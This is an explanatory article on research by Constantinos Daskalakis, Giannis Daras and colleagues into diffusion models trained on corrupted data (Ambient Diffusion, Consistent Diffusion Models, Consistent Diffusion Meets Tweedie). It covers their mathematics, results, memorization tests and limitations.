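# Constantinos Daskalakis's work on diffusion models trained on corrupted data

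## How diffusion models learn, and the Ambient Diffusion paper of 2023

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The 2022 image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen work this way. Training a diffusion model normally takes many clean (undamaged) examples. Since 2023, Constantinos Daskalakis, a theoretical computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has co-written a series of papers with Giannis Daras and others on two weaknesses of these models: errors build up while a model generates an image, and clean training data is often scarce, so developers have to use images that are noisy, blurred or incomplete.

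Daras is an author on all of these papers, but Daskalakis is on only some of them. *Consistent Diffusion Models* (Daras, Dimakis and colleagues, 2023), which addressed the accumulating errors, appeared in February 2023 with Daskalakis as one of its four authors. *Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for corrupted data three months later. Its six authors are Giannis Daras, Kulin Shah, Yuval Dagan, Aravind Gollakota, Alexandros Dimakis and Adam Klivans. Daskalakis joined the work on corrupted data afterwards, with papers from 2024 on that build on *Ambient Diffusion*. The research continues, sometimes without him. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Daras, adapted the idea to text and protein sequences.

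### Noise, denoisers and scores

Training a diffusion model starts with a clean image x₀, represented as a long list of numbers. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each number gives x_t = x₀ + σ_t·η, where η is standard Gaussian noise and σ_t, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the added noise. The noise level starts at zero and grows with the time t until, at t = 1, the image is almost indistinguishable from pure noise. Some treatments, such as Lu's *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), also multiply the clean image by a factor that shrinks as t grows. Daras, Dimakis and colleagues don't rescale it, which keeps the formulas shorter.

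Generation runs this process backwards using a denoiser, a network h(x, t) that takes a noisy image x at time t and estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. For example, suppose each image is a single number drawn from N(0, 1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 2. Noisy observations then have variance 1 + 4 = 5, of which the clean data contributes one fifth, so the best estimate of the clean value is one fifth of the observation. If x = 5, the estimate is 1, but the clean values that could have produced x are scattered around 1 with variance 4/5. Many different pictures could have produced a very noisy photograph, and their average is a blur, so a sampler (the procedure that generates an image) cannot denoise once and stop.

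What the sampler needs at each step is a direction, and the score supplies it. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data: it points from x towards places where noisy data is more common. In the example the noisy data follows N(0, 5), whose log-density is −x²/10 plus a constant, so the slope at x = 5 is −5/5 = −1. Tweedie's formula gets the same number from the denoiser:

score = (best denoised estimate − x) / σ² = (1 − 5) / 4 = −1.

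It is not a coincidence of Gaussian data. The density of noisy data at x is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible clean point a. The slope of each bell curve at x equals its height there times (a − x)/σ². Add up the slopes and divide by the total height, which is what differentiating a logarithm amounts to, and the result is the average of (a − x)/σ² over clean points, each weighted by how probably it produced x. The average of a under those weights is exactly the denoised estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) takes the same route to the identity. (Anyone who checks the formula in *Ambient Diffusion* will find σ_t printed where σ_t² belongs. Taken literally, the misprint would give −2 in the example.)

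The standard training method is denoising score matching. The trainer draws a clean image x₀, adds noise to get x_t, runs the network h on the result and penalizes the squared error ‖h(x_t, t) − x₀‖². Among all fixed guesses, the mean has the smallest expected squared error, so a network that sees enough noisy versions of enough images moves towards the conditional average of x₀ given x_t, even though the trainer never supplies that average. Tweedie's formula turns this average into the score. Pascal Vincent worked out this equivalence between denoising and score matching in 2011.

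Training this way requires clean data because the penalty depends on the clean image x₀. Replacing x₀ with noisy images, and changing nothing else, would produce a model that generates noisy images. In the example, the model would generate numbers from N(0, 5) instead of the target, N(0, 1).

After training, the sampler starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level a little at a time, calling the denoiser at each step. One simple rule replaces the current sample x with a weighted average of x and its denoised estimate. In a single step from σ = 2 to σ = 1, the weights are one half each, so an x of 5 with a denoised estimate of 1 moves to 3. Very many small steps would have ended near 3.16. Errors compound because every input after the first is the model's own earlier output. The February 2023 paper counters this by requiring the denoiser's guess to match the average of its later guesses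 along its own path.

To judge the finished images, most of these papers use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recorded the activations of a late layer as a list of features for each image. With mean m and covariance matrix C for the generated features, and m_r and C_r for the real ones, the score is

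‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C·C_r)^½).

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. For single numbers, the formula is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so the mistaken model above, with N(0, 5) in place of N(0, 1), would score (√5 − 1)² ≈ 1.53. Heusel and colleagues checked that adding more noise, blur or black rectangles to images steadily raises the score. But because the score compares whole sets, a model that only reproduced its training images would do very well on it.

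### Why anyone trains on damaged images

In some fields, researchers have only partial or degraded measurements to train on. Daras, Shah and colleagues open their paper with two examples. Nobody can photograph a black hole directly, and high-quality magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) requires long scans, which are uncomfortable for patients and give them time to move and spoil the picture. Researchers in such fields hope to learn what undamaged images look like as a population, even when no single one can be recovered. In 2018, AmbientGAN showed that this is possible in principle with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Its theory assumed an infinitely powerful discriminator, the part of a GAN that separates real from generated images, so it did not carry over to diffusion models.

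The other motive for training on corrupted data is to reduce copying. Around the start of 2023, two groups showed that diffusion models reproduce particular training images, which is known as memorization. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained models on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 faces from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, then compared 10,000 generated faces from each model with its training set. With 300 training faces, most outputs were extremely close to a training image. With 3,000, they still found blatant copies, but infrequently. With the full set, the outputs were on average no closer to the training faces than those faces were to each other. They also pointed out that FID, the field's main quality measure, favours models that memorize when it is used to rank GANs, so it did not help detect the problem.

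In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, usually cited under the name of co-author Nicholas Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to recover training images as an attacker would. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all, and looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly identical images. They recovered 94 training images by a strict pixel-distance test, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. This yield was tiny, even though the search targeted the images most likely to be recovered. Small models leaked far more. From 16 models trained on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, they recovered 1,280 distinct images, 2.5% of the dataset. Privacy also worsened as FID improved during training, with the success rate of a test for whether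 a given image had been in the training set rising from 7% to nearly 100%.

As defences, they proposed removing duplicates, training with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one example can influence the model), and planting known "canary" images as an audit. *Responsible Diffusion*, a 2025 survey, still lists these three, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) still treats extraction as a privacy and copyright concern. Daras, Shah and colleagues instead proposed damaging the training images on purpose, because a model that never receives a complete image should have a harder time reproducing one.

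### Hiding pixels that the trainer already has

In the main version of their method, every training image has permanently lost a random share of its pixels, and the trainer knows which ones. Training as usual, with the penalty computed only on the surviving pixels, fails because the network's output in the gaps doesn't affect the penalty. Any function that is right on the surviving pixels minimizes the penalty, even if its output elsewhere is nonsense.

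Ambient Diffusion trains a network on images with missing pixels by deleting a few more. Take an image of 100 pixels with 80% deleted, so that 20 survive. The trainer hides a further tenth of the survivors, leaving about 18 visible and 2 hidden, adds the usual Gaussian noise, and has the network predict the whole image. The penalty is then calculated on all 20 surviving pixels, including the 2 hidden ones. The input has 82 blanks, and nothing in it distinguishes those 2 from the 80 whose values are unknown. Each blank has a 2 in 82 chance, about 2.4%, of counting towards the penalty, so the network can do well on average only by filling in every blank as well as possible. Daras and colleagues compare this to an exam in which the teacher grades a random subset of the questions and the students do not know which.

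The penalty is ‖A(h(Ã, Ãx_t, t) − x₀)‖², where A is the mask of pixels that survive in the data and Ã is the smaller mask left after the extra deletion. Although x₀ appears in the formula, applying A means that training uses only values present in the damaged dataset.

Theorem 4.1 shows that this works if, for every reduced mask Ã the network may receive, the average of AᵀA over the original masks A that could have produced it has full rank. For deleted pixels, this means that each blank has some positive chance of being graded. Exactly one function then minimizes the penalty, and it is the average clean image given the visible noisy pixels, E[x₀ | Ãx_t, Ã]. The proof uses the gap f between the network's output and that average. The expected penalty is the sum of a part that no network can reduce and a part that weights the square of f by the average of AᵀA. With full rank, the second part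 is zero only when f is zero everywhere. The same argument covers images with a missing rectangle, where the trainer removes a second rectangle, and data that consists of random projections, where the trainer drops one of them.

The theorem allows the extra deletion to be arbitrarily small, provided it is not zero. In principle, a small amount is good because the network then works with nearly everything the data contains. In practice, with 90% of pixels already gone, hiding a tenth of the rest gives each blank only about a 1.1% chance of being graded, and the researchers found that they had to hide more before the network learned to fill the gaps. For faces at that level, they hid 30% of the remaining pixels, which raises the chance to about 3.2%. Training at 80% deletion and above also sometimes diverged, and they then restarted it from an earlier checkpoint.

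### Why the samples are only approximate

The theorem gives a denoiser for images with missing pixels, but a sampler needs the denoiser for complete noisy images, E[x₀ | x_t], because Tweedie's formula uses it. One could give the network a complete image and a mask with no holes, but it has not been trained on such inputs. If each pixel is deleted independently with probability 0.8, a 100-pixel image stays complete with probability 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰.

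Daras and colleagues therefore approximate by drawing one random mask, keeping it for the entire generation, and at every step treating the network's estimate from the visible pixels as if it came from the full image. In effect, the sampler generates a scattered subset of pixels properly and fills in the rest with their average given that subset, which loses detail because averages are smooth. They also tried a more computationally intensive sampler that compares estimates under several masks and pushes them to agree. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID from 11.70 to 11.59 with 20% of pixels deleted and made no improvement at 80%. An appendix proves that whenever corrupted samples determine the clean distribution, the masked denoiser does too, but the researchers had no practical algorithm for recovering the distribution from the denoiser.

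The cost is visible in the FID scores of models trained from scratch on faces (CelebA-HQ), animal faces (AFHQ) and CIFAR-10:

| Share of pixels deleted | CelebA-HQ | AFHQ | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.26 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 4.18 | 4.47 | 11.70 |
| 40% | – | 6.96 | 18.85 |
| 60% | 6.08 | 10.11 | 28.88 |
| 80% | 11.19 | 16.78 | 46.27 |
| 90% | 25.53 | 41.00 | – |

The model does well on faces. With 60% of every training image missing, its score is less than double the clean value, even though it has never received a whole face. On CIFAR-10, removing a fifth of the pixels multiplies the score by six, and removing 80% multiplies it by 25. The researchers suggest that low resolution may be the cause, since CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels across and the face images are 64. The CIFAR-10 scores are still better at every level of corruption than those of AmbientGAN, the only earlier method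 with published results on that dataset. An ordinary diffusion model without the extra deletion did well at low corruption, but its performance collapsed at high corruption.

The same network did much better at restoring damaged images. On faces with 60% of pixels missing, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 31.51 decibels in one pass, against 28.21 for DPS, a reconstruction method that took 100 passes with a diffusion model trained on clean images. The comparison favors the network a little, because average-looking guesses score well on this measure and the network is trained to produce them. Still, Theorem 4.1 covers filling in missing pixels, and the gap between these results and the FID scores suggests that much of the lost quality comes from the improvised sampler.

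### The memorization test

Daras and colleagues tested whether damaged data reduces copying by fine-tuning DeepFloyd IF (continuing its training) on 3,000 CelebA faces. The model was then one of the strongest openly available image generators. They fine-tuned one copy on the clean faces and another on the same number of faces with 80% of the pixels deleted. They generated 10,000 images from each model and, following Somepalli and colleagues, found the most similar training image for each. They measured similarity as closeness in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Values above about 0.95 correspond roughly to the same person, and values below 0.75 are typical of two random faces.

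The model fine-tuned on clean faces often produced near-copies. For the model fine-tuned on damaged faces, the whole distribution of similarities was clearly lower, and the researchers saw no near-identical images among its outputs, although they had trained it to convergence. When they repeated the experiment on the full CelebA set at several levels of deletion, similarities fell as deletion increased. When they cut the training set to 300 damaged faces, they also observed no copying, but the samples were of very low quality.

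That last run shows the main difficulty in interpreting the result. Deleting pixels lowers image quality and similarity together, and the test does not hold one fixed while varying the other. A smeared face resembles everything less, including its own original, so part of the drop in similarity could come from lower image quality alone. Daras and colleagues present the method as a way to trade memorization against fidelity, and they leave the exact tradeoff as an open problem. The test also measures images the model generates freely, and does not include an attack like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, in which someone searches for particular images.

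The paper's restoration results give a further reason for caution. A network trained on faces with 80% of the pixels missing can fill in such a face rather well, at 26.80 decibels. The remaining 20% of the pixels therefore still carry much of the picture, and a model that retained those pixels for one training face would have most of what it needs to rebuild that face.

The researchers say they cannot make strict privacy claims about any training image without assumptions about the data distribution, and they "strongly discourage" using the algorithm where privacy matters until there is more research. The abstract on Daras's website describes models that "do not memorize any individual training sample", but the abstract in the NeurIPS 2023 listing uses the weaker phrase "less likely to memorize", which is all the experiment supports.

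The method also cannot handle noisy measurements, because it assumes that the surviving pixels are exact. This matters for the scientific uses, since measurements from a scanner or a telescope are always noisy.

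## Consistent Diffusion Models: correcting errors that build up during generation

If a diffusion model's denoiser were perfect, the partly denoised images it produces during generation would follow the same distribution as the noisy images it trained on. Real denoisers make small errors that accumulate, so the model's inputs move further from the training distribution as generation proceeds, a problem called sampling drift.

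The example of numbers drawn from N(0, 1) shows why the errors compound. At σ = 1 the noisy training data follows N(0, 2), so about 95% of it lies within 2.8 of zero, and only about 2 in 100,000 training inputs are 6 or more from zero. If earlier errors leave a sample at 6, the network's estimate there is mostly extrapolation, so its next error is likely to be larger and to push the sample further away.

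Most earlier remedies changed the sampler. Score matching cannot correct the drift directly, because a drifted sample has no clean original to compare with the network's guess. *Consistent Diffusion Models*, a February 2023 paper that Daskalakis co-wrote, adds a second loss that doesn't need a clean original. Daras and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2023.

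### The consistency property

Take a noisy image x at time t and let the model finish generating from it many times, with fresh randomness in each run. The denoiser is consistent if its guess equals the average of the finished images, for every x and t:

h(x, t) = E_h[x₀ | x_t = x].

The subscript h means the average is over the model's own generation process. That process has to be random. In a step that lowers the variance σ² by a small amount δ, the sampler adds δ times the score to x, plus new Gaussian noise of variance δ.

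Finishing every image many times would be very expensive. Lemma 3.1 gives an equivalent condition that involves only part of the path: for every lower time t′,

h(x, t) = E_h[h(x_t′, t′) | x_t = x],

together with h(x, 0) = x. A quantity whose expected later value always equals its present value is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Here, individual guesses may rise or fall as the noise comes off, but on average they stay put.

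In the example, the best guess from x = 5 at σ = 2 is 1. Samples that move from there to σ = 1 have an average position of 2 and a variance of 1.2. The best guess at σ = 1 is half the observation, so the guesses still average 2/2 = 1. The deterministic sampler from the previous section would instead move 5 to about 3.16, where the guess is 1.58, even though the denoiser is perfect. Daras and colleagues warn that other samplers can produce the right distribution at every noise level and still have the wrong probabilities for moving from one point to another.

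Consistency alone doesn't make a denoiser correct. Suppose the network has learned the denoiser for N(0, 4) by mistake. From x = 5 at σ = 2 it predicts 2.5. Its samples at σ = 1 average 3.125, and its predictions from those samples average 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5. The network passes the consistency test but generates the wrong data, so training also needs score matching to tie the model to the real distribution.

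### Why accuracy in one region could be enough

Theorem 3.2 combines consistency with another condition, conservativeness, which means that at each time the model's score is the gradient of the log of some probability density. An arbitrary network output need not be the gradient of anything. The theorem has two parts. First, a bounded, continuous h satisfies both conditions exactly when it is the ideal denoiser for some clean distribution. Second, if it also matches the target's denoiser on any open set of images, however small, at a single time, then it matches everywhere and at all times. (The Gaussian example has an unbounded denoiser and so falls outside the theorem as stated, but pixel values have fixed limits.)

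The proof begins with Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random paths. It splits the change in h along the reverse path into a predictable part and a random part that averages to zero. A martingale has no predictable part. Setting that part to zero and substituting h = x + σ²s, which is Tweedie's formula rearranged, leaves an equation for the score s alone. With the variance v = σ² as the clock, it reads

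∂s/∂v = J_s s + ½Δs,

where J_s is the matrix of first derivatives of s, and Δs adds up the second derivatives of each coordinate. In the example s = −x/(1 + v), and both sides equal x/(1 + v)².

True scores obey the same equation. Gaussian noise spreads a density p as heat spreads through a solid, so p follows the heat equation ∂p/∂v = ½Δp, a special case of the Fokker–Planck equation for random processes. Rewriting this equation in terms of log p and taking the gradient gives the equation for s. Conversely, if s satisfies that equation and is conservative, it comes from densities that must follow the heat equation, which has only one solution from a given starting density. These are therefore the densities of some clean distribution with noise added, and h is its denoiser.

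For the second part, Daras and colleagues use the fact that Gaussian noise makes the score analytic, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. If two such scores agree on one region at a given time, they agree at every x at that time. Equal scores imply equal densities, since both densities integrate to 1. A Fourier transform then turns the addition of noise into multiplication by a function that is never zero, and dividing by that function shows that the two clean distributions are the same.

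This elegant result depends on exact agreement. The functions x and x + 10⁻⁹x²⁰ are both analytic and differ by at most a billionth between −1 and 1, but by 10¹¹ at x = 10. Similarly, a network that is very accurate on familiar images could in principle be badly wrong elsewhere. Daras and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds only as the error approaches zero, and they leave the effect of realistic errors to future work. They also assume conservativeness without testing or enforcing it. *Consistent Sampling and Simulation* (2025), a later paper on molecular dynamics, uses a network that is conservative by design.

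### The added loss and its cost

The new loss penalizes the squared gap between the two sides of the martingale condition:

½‖E_h[h(x_t′, t′) | x_t = x] − h(x, t)‖².

Training adds the consistency loss to the ordinary score-matching loss with a weight λ. In each iteration, the model's sampler takes six steps from x_t to a slightly lower time t′, and the consistency loss compares the model's predictions at the two ends. Short windows are enough because consistency over every short interval implies consistency over the whole path. Even with short windows, training takes about 1.5 times as long as with score matching alone.

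The loss squares an average, and estimating that average from a single sample would also penalize the natural scatter of the guesses. In the example, guesses at σ = 1 have a variance of 0.3, so even a perfect denoiser would have an average squared gap of 0.3. The algorithm therefore draws two independent samples at t′ and multiplies their gaps. This product averages to the square of the mean gap, which is zero for a perfect denoiser.

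Daras and colleagues also simplify the gradient. Changing the network changes both its guesses and the samples it generates, and they drop the term for the second effect to save computation. They justify this by noting that the remaining term is zero when the model is consistent, so training does not change a model that is already consistent.

The pseudocode in the conference version by Daras and colleagues shows a less obvious limitation. Every x_t is a real image with noise added, so the loss can correct only the drift that builds up over six steps, while a sample may drift much further over a full generation. The paper mentions starting from the model's own samples as an alternative, but the published algorithm does not do this. The weight λ also needs care, because too large a value made the images worse. Presumably the network then becomes consistent with some diffusion process at the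 expense of matching the right one, as with N(0, 4) above.

### Small gains in image quality

Daras and colleagues built on the code and settings of EDM, the models from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), which they considered the best available at the time. They retrained EDM as a baseline and trained matching models with the added loss. "Conditional" models receive the class of image to generate. For FFHQ, a collection of human faces, they only fine-tuned an existing model for 5,000 steps. The FID scores (lower is better) are:

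| Dataset | With consistency loss | EDM, retrained | EDM, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, conditional | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10, unconditional | 1.95 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| AFHQ | 2.21 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| FFHQ, fine-tuned | 2.61 | 2.68 | – |

The published AFHQ model is clearly better than both new models, but it was trained on batches of 512 images, while they were trained on batches of 256. On CIFAR-10, the new scores were a record at the time. The February 2023 abstract called them state-of-the-art, but the conference abstract says only that the method improves quality.

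The gains over the retrained baselines are between 2% and 3%, and those over the published CIFAR-10 scores are about 1%. The EDM paper puts random variation in FID at around ±2%. *The FID Lottery* (2026), which measured several hundred networks trained on ImageNet, found that retraining with a different random seed changes FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network. It recommends treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. The CIFAR-10 record is inconclusive by that standard. The gains over the retrained models are above the threshold, but each comes from a single pair of runs.

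For the models trained from scratch, each figure is also the best of 40 checkpoints, and each checkpoint's score is the lowest from three sets of 50,000 images. Both models had the same advantage, but the comparison depends on each run's luckiest checkpoint. On AFHQ, the new model's score rose from 2.25 to 2.44 between 180,000 and 200,000 iterations, almost four times the reported gain of 0.05.

The scores at fixed checkpoints are better evidence. Across the three models trained from scratch, the version with the consistency loss scored better at 16 of 18 scheduled checkpoints. These are not 18 independent tests, since neighbouring checkpoints belong to the same run, but the direction is fairly steady. The extra training time weakens the case again. Training with the loss takes 1.5 times as long, so 100,000 iterations with it take about as long as 150,000 without it. Compared at equal training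 time, ordinary training does better on conditional CIFAR-10 (1.85 against 1.88) and unconditional CIFAR-10 (2.09 against 2.14), and worse on AFHQ (2.43 against 2.30).

Daras and colleagues also generated 64 pairs of images, each pair from the same noise. They judged the image made with the new loss considerably better in 14 pairs and saw no significant difference in the rest.

### Leaving out score matching at low noise

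A more interesting experiment tests whether accuracy really spreads. Daras and colleagues omitted score matching for the 20% of times closest to the clean image and relied on the consistency loss there. They trained each model for only 10,000 steps on conditional CIFAR-10, so the scores are worse overall:

| Training and sampling | FID |
|---|---|
| Score matching only | 5.81 |
| Both losses at all times | 5.45 |
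| No score matching at the lowest 20% of times | 6.59 |
| Same model, sampling stopped before those times | 14.52 |

Stopping early means taking the denoiser's guess at the 20% mark as the final image. Continuing through the times without score matching cuts the FID from 14.52 to 6.59, so the network had learned something useful about those times. It had learned less than it would have from ordinary training, which gives a better FID of 5.81.

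The experiment lacks a control model trained with neither loss at those times. A network that handles the other 80% well might extrapolate to slightly lower noise without help, and the table can't separate that from the effect of the consistency loss. The result still mattered for later papers in the series, which use the consistency loss below the noise level of noisy training data, where score matching is unavailable.

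### A different method with almost the same name

*Consistency Models* (Song, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2023) appeared within weeks of this paper, and people easily confuse the two methods. The network in *Consistency Models* maps noise directly to a finished image, so generation can take a single step. Daras and colleagues wanted better images and kept the many steps.

Lai, Takida and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Equivalence of Consistency-Type Models* that the two conditions are closely related. If the random path in the consistency property becomes deterministic, there is nothing left to average over, so the output must stay constant along the path, which is the condition of Song and colleagues. But a consistency model and a denoiser have different outputs. In the example, the deterministic path from 5 at σ = 2 passes through 3.16 at σ = 1 and ends at 2.24. A consistency model should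 return 2.24 at both points, while the best denoiser returns 1 at σ = 2 and 1.58 at σ = 1.

Lai and colleagues also proved that, for a smooth denoiser with h(x, 0) = x, consistency is equivalent to the equation for s above, which they call the score Fokker–Planck equation. Daras and colleagues had proved one direction. The equivalence links the loss used by Daras and colleagues to *FP-Diffusion*, by Lai, Takida and colleagues, which penalizes violations of that equation directly. The two losses have the same ideal solution, but training with them can go quite differently, and the equivalence paper left an experimental comparison to later work.

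### Later tests

Other researchers have tested the consistency loss in speech synthesis. In *Multi-GradSpeech*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 124 hours of Mandarin from 50 speakers, with and without the loss. Fifteen listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. For two speakers with 9 to 11 hours of recordings each, the loss made almost no difference (3.90 against 3.88). For two speakers with between 1 and 1.5 hours, it raised the rating from 2.94 to 3.23 and cut the word error rate from 6.57% to 6.06%. This fits the theory, since drift should do the most harm where the model has learned the score poorly, but four speakers are a small sample.

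Niemann, Martínez Muñoz and Suárez Gonzalez (2026), in *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker–Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models*, question this explanation. They tested the Fokker–Planck penalty on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 20 training runs per method. It lowered the average FID from 20.32 to 16.25, but simply penalizing large scores lowered it to 17.50 with almost no extra computation. Strengthening the Fokker–Planck penalty even increased violations of the equation. They suspect that the benefit comes from general regularization, meaning that almost any restraint on the network helps a little. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.41 for the baseline, so the ranking of the penalties is uncertain. They did not test the loss of Daras and colleagues, but its benefit might also come from general regularization, because the 2023 experiments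 never compared it with a simpler penalty.

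## Learning from noisy images alone, and what it does to memorization

*Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis, 2024) addresses noisy measurements, which the 2023 method for missing pixels could not handle. Every training image is complete but carries Gaussian noise of a known standard deviation σ_n. The paper was Daskalakis's first on corrupted data, and it combines the two earlier lines of work. It uses further corruption, the idea behind *Ambient Diffusion*, for noise levels above σ_n and the consistency loss for those below.

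Each training image is x_n = x₀ + σ_n·η, where x₀ is the clean image, η is noise and σ_n is the noise level. The trainer has x_n and σ_n but never x₀. Researchers could already learn to denoise such images without clean examples by using Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE). This 1981 formula replaces the comparison to a clean image with a term that measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. To get a generator, they then either trained a diffusion model on the denoised images or stopped generation at σ_n and used the denoiser's estimate as the final image.

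Both routes generate averages. In the running example, clean values follow N(0, 1). If σ_n = 1, the data follows N(0, 2) and the best estimate of a clean value is half the observation, so the estimates follow N(0, ½). A model of those estimates has half the correct variance. With photographs, the generated images lack fine detail.

### Above the noise level

Take a training image and add more Gaussian noise, until the total noise level is σ_t. Variances of independent noise add up, so the extra noise has variance σ_t² − σ_n². The result, x_t, is a clean image plus noise of variance σ_t². It is also a training image plus noise of variance σ_t² − σ_n². Either way it is the same variable with the same density, so it has only one score, and Tweedie's formula gives that score twice:

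(E[x₀ | x_t] − x_t) / σ_t² = (E[x_n | x_t] − x_t) / (σ_t² − σ_n²).

Everything on the right is within the trainer's reach. E[x_n | x_t] is the average training image behind x_t, and ordinary denoising score matching learns it, with the noisy training image as the target. Solving for the clean estimate gives

E[x₀ | x_t] = σ_t²/(σ_t² − σ_n²) · E[x_n | x_t] − σ_n²/(σ_t² − σ_n²) · x_t.

In the example, let x_t = 5 at σ_t = 2. The training values have variance 2, out of a total variance of 5, so the best estimate of the σ = 1 value is (2/5)·5 = 2. The formula then gives (4/3)·2 − (1/3)·5 = 1, the clean estimate found earlier. The noise added to the training values makes up three quarters of the total noise variance, and removing it moves the estimate three quarters of the way from 5 to 1. The formula extends this move by the remaining quarter.

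Daras and colleagues build this conversion into the loss, so that the network outputs the clean estimate directly:

‖((σ_t² − σ_n²)/σ_t²) · h(x_t, t) + (σ_n²/σ_t²) · x_t − x_n‖².

The first two terms give the guess at the training image implied by h, the network's guess at the clean image. In the example they add up to ¾h + 5/4, and since the targets average 2, the best h is 1. By Theorem 3.1, the ideal denoiser E[x₀ | x_t] is the only minimizer at every noise level above σ_n. Unlike SURE, the loss requires no derivatives of the network. An earlier method, Noisier2Noise, also predicted noisy images from noisier ones, but it required a new training run for each noise level.

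The conversion amplifies errors when σ_t is close to σ_n. At σ_t = 1.1 in the example, it multiplies E[x_n | x_t] by 1.21/0.21, or about 5.8, so any error in estimating the training image becomes almost six times as large in the clean estimate.

### Below the noise level

The ambient loss cannot train the model at noise levels below σ_n, because adding noise cannot produce an image with less noise than that. Stopping generation at σ_n would bring back the blur. Daras and colleagues therefore use the consistency loss for the lower noise levels. They rely on the theorem from *Consistent Diffusion Models* that a consistent denoiser is correct everywhere if it is correct in one region at one diffusion time and its score is a gradient.

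For example, suppose the score at variance v = σ² is −a·x, where a depends on v. Consistency then requires da/dv = −a², whose solutions are a = 1/(v + C). Each C is the variance of a possible clean distribution, and consistency alone does not determine C, which is why a denoiser for N(0, 4) passed the consistency test in the earlier example. But the ambient loss fixes the score at v = 1, where the data follows N(0, 2) and a = ½. So C = 1, and the score at v = 0 is −x, the score of N(0, 1).

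The consistency loss needs inputs at noise levels for which there are no real images. The algorithm makes them by adding noise to a training image and running the model's sampler to a noise level below σ_n. It then applies the loss over one more short step. At low noise, the network learns from its own samples, which early in training come from a denoiser that is still inaccurate. The extra sampling makes training take about three times as long as usual.

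The word "exact" in the paper's title describes the resulting models in the ideal case. The theorem assumes that the network can represent any function and that training perfectly minimizes the loss, averaged over the whole population of noisy images. *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024), a later paper from the same group, adds the condition "given infinite (noisy) data".

The condition is hard to meet because noise nearly flattens the fine structure of a distribution. A ripple in the clean density that repeats every 2σ_n keeps 0.7% of its height after the noise, and one that repeats every σ_n keeps about three billionths. Recovering either ripple requires measuring what is left and magnifying it. Lu, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution*, prove that with n noisy samples the best achievable error shrinks only like 1/(log n)². At that rate, cutting the error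 to a quarter requires squaring the number of images, for example from 50,000 to 2.5 billion.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on noisy faces

For the main experiment, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the strongest openly available image generator, on the FFHQ faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. SDXL's diffusion model generates latents, the smaller arrays of numbers that an encoder produces by compressing pictures. The researchers encoded the clean faces and then added noise to the latents, so the noise was exactly Gaussian, as the theory requires. Most real cases are harder because the noise is in the photograph itself, and the encoder would distort it.

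They used four noise levels, labeled by SDXL's time steps: t_n = 0 (clean), 100, 500 and 800. In the convention used so far, σ_n is about 0.34, 1.6 and 5.1 at the last three. They trained small add-on matrices and left SDXL's own weights unchanged. They used only the ambient loss for most of the training and added the consistency loss for the last 50,000 steps. At t_n = 800, the consistency loss had to be weighted a hundred times less than at the other levels, because training collapsed with larger loss weights.

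To test denoising, they added noise to 32 faces at four levels and measured the squared error of each model's restorations in latent space:

| Noise level of the test | Trained at t_n = 100 | Trained at t_n = 500 | Trained at t_n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.3369 | 0.3377 | 0.3375 |
| 800 | 0.2974 | 0.2978 | 0.3001 |
| 500 | 0.2153 | 0.2159 | 0.2182 |
| 100 | 0.0405 | 0.0409 | 0.0411 |

The models' squared errors differ by at most 1.5%. By this measure, a model trained on faces that were almost pure noise removes light noise nearly as well as one trained on nearly clean faces. But squared error is a poor test of fine detail.

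FID is a better measure, and it differs between the models. Daras and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated faces per model. Without the consistency loss, FID worsens sharply as the training noise grows, and the faces become visibly blurrier. With the loss, FID stays close to that of the model fine-tuned on clean faces up to t_n = 500, but is worse at 800. The version with the consistency loss did better at every noise level.

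It is unclear how much of this SDXL learned from the noisy faces, because it had already trained on a huge number of images without this noise, many of which must have shown faces. It could therefore denoise at low noise levels before the experiment began. The denoising test has no result for SDXL before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much it had left to learn. Lu and colleagues make the related criticism that the experiments show fine-tuning works with noisy images, but leave open whether a model can learn from noisy images alone.

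In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on noisy chest X-rays. The X-rays it generated beforehand looked very different from real ones. Afterwards they looked much more similar, and they were less blurry when training included the consistency loss. The model clearly learned something new from the noisy data, although the researchers present only sample images and no scores.

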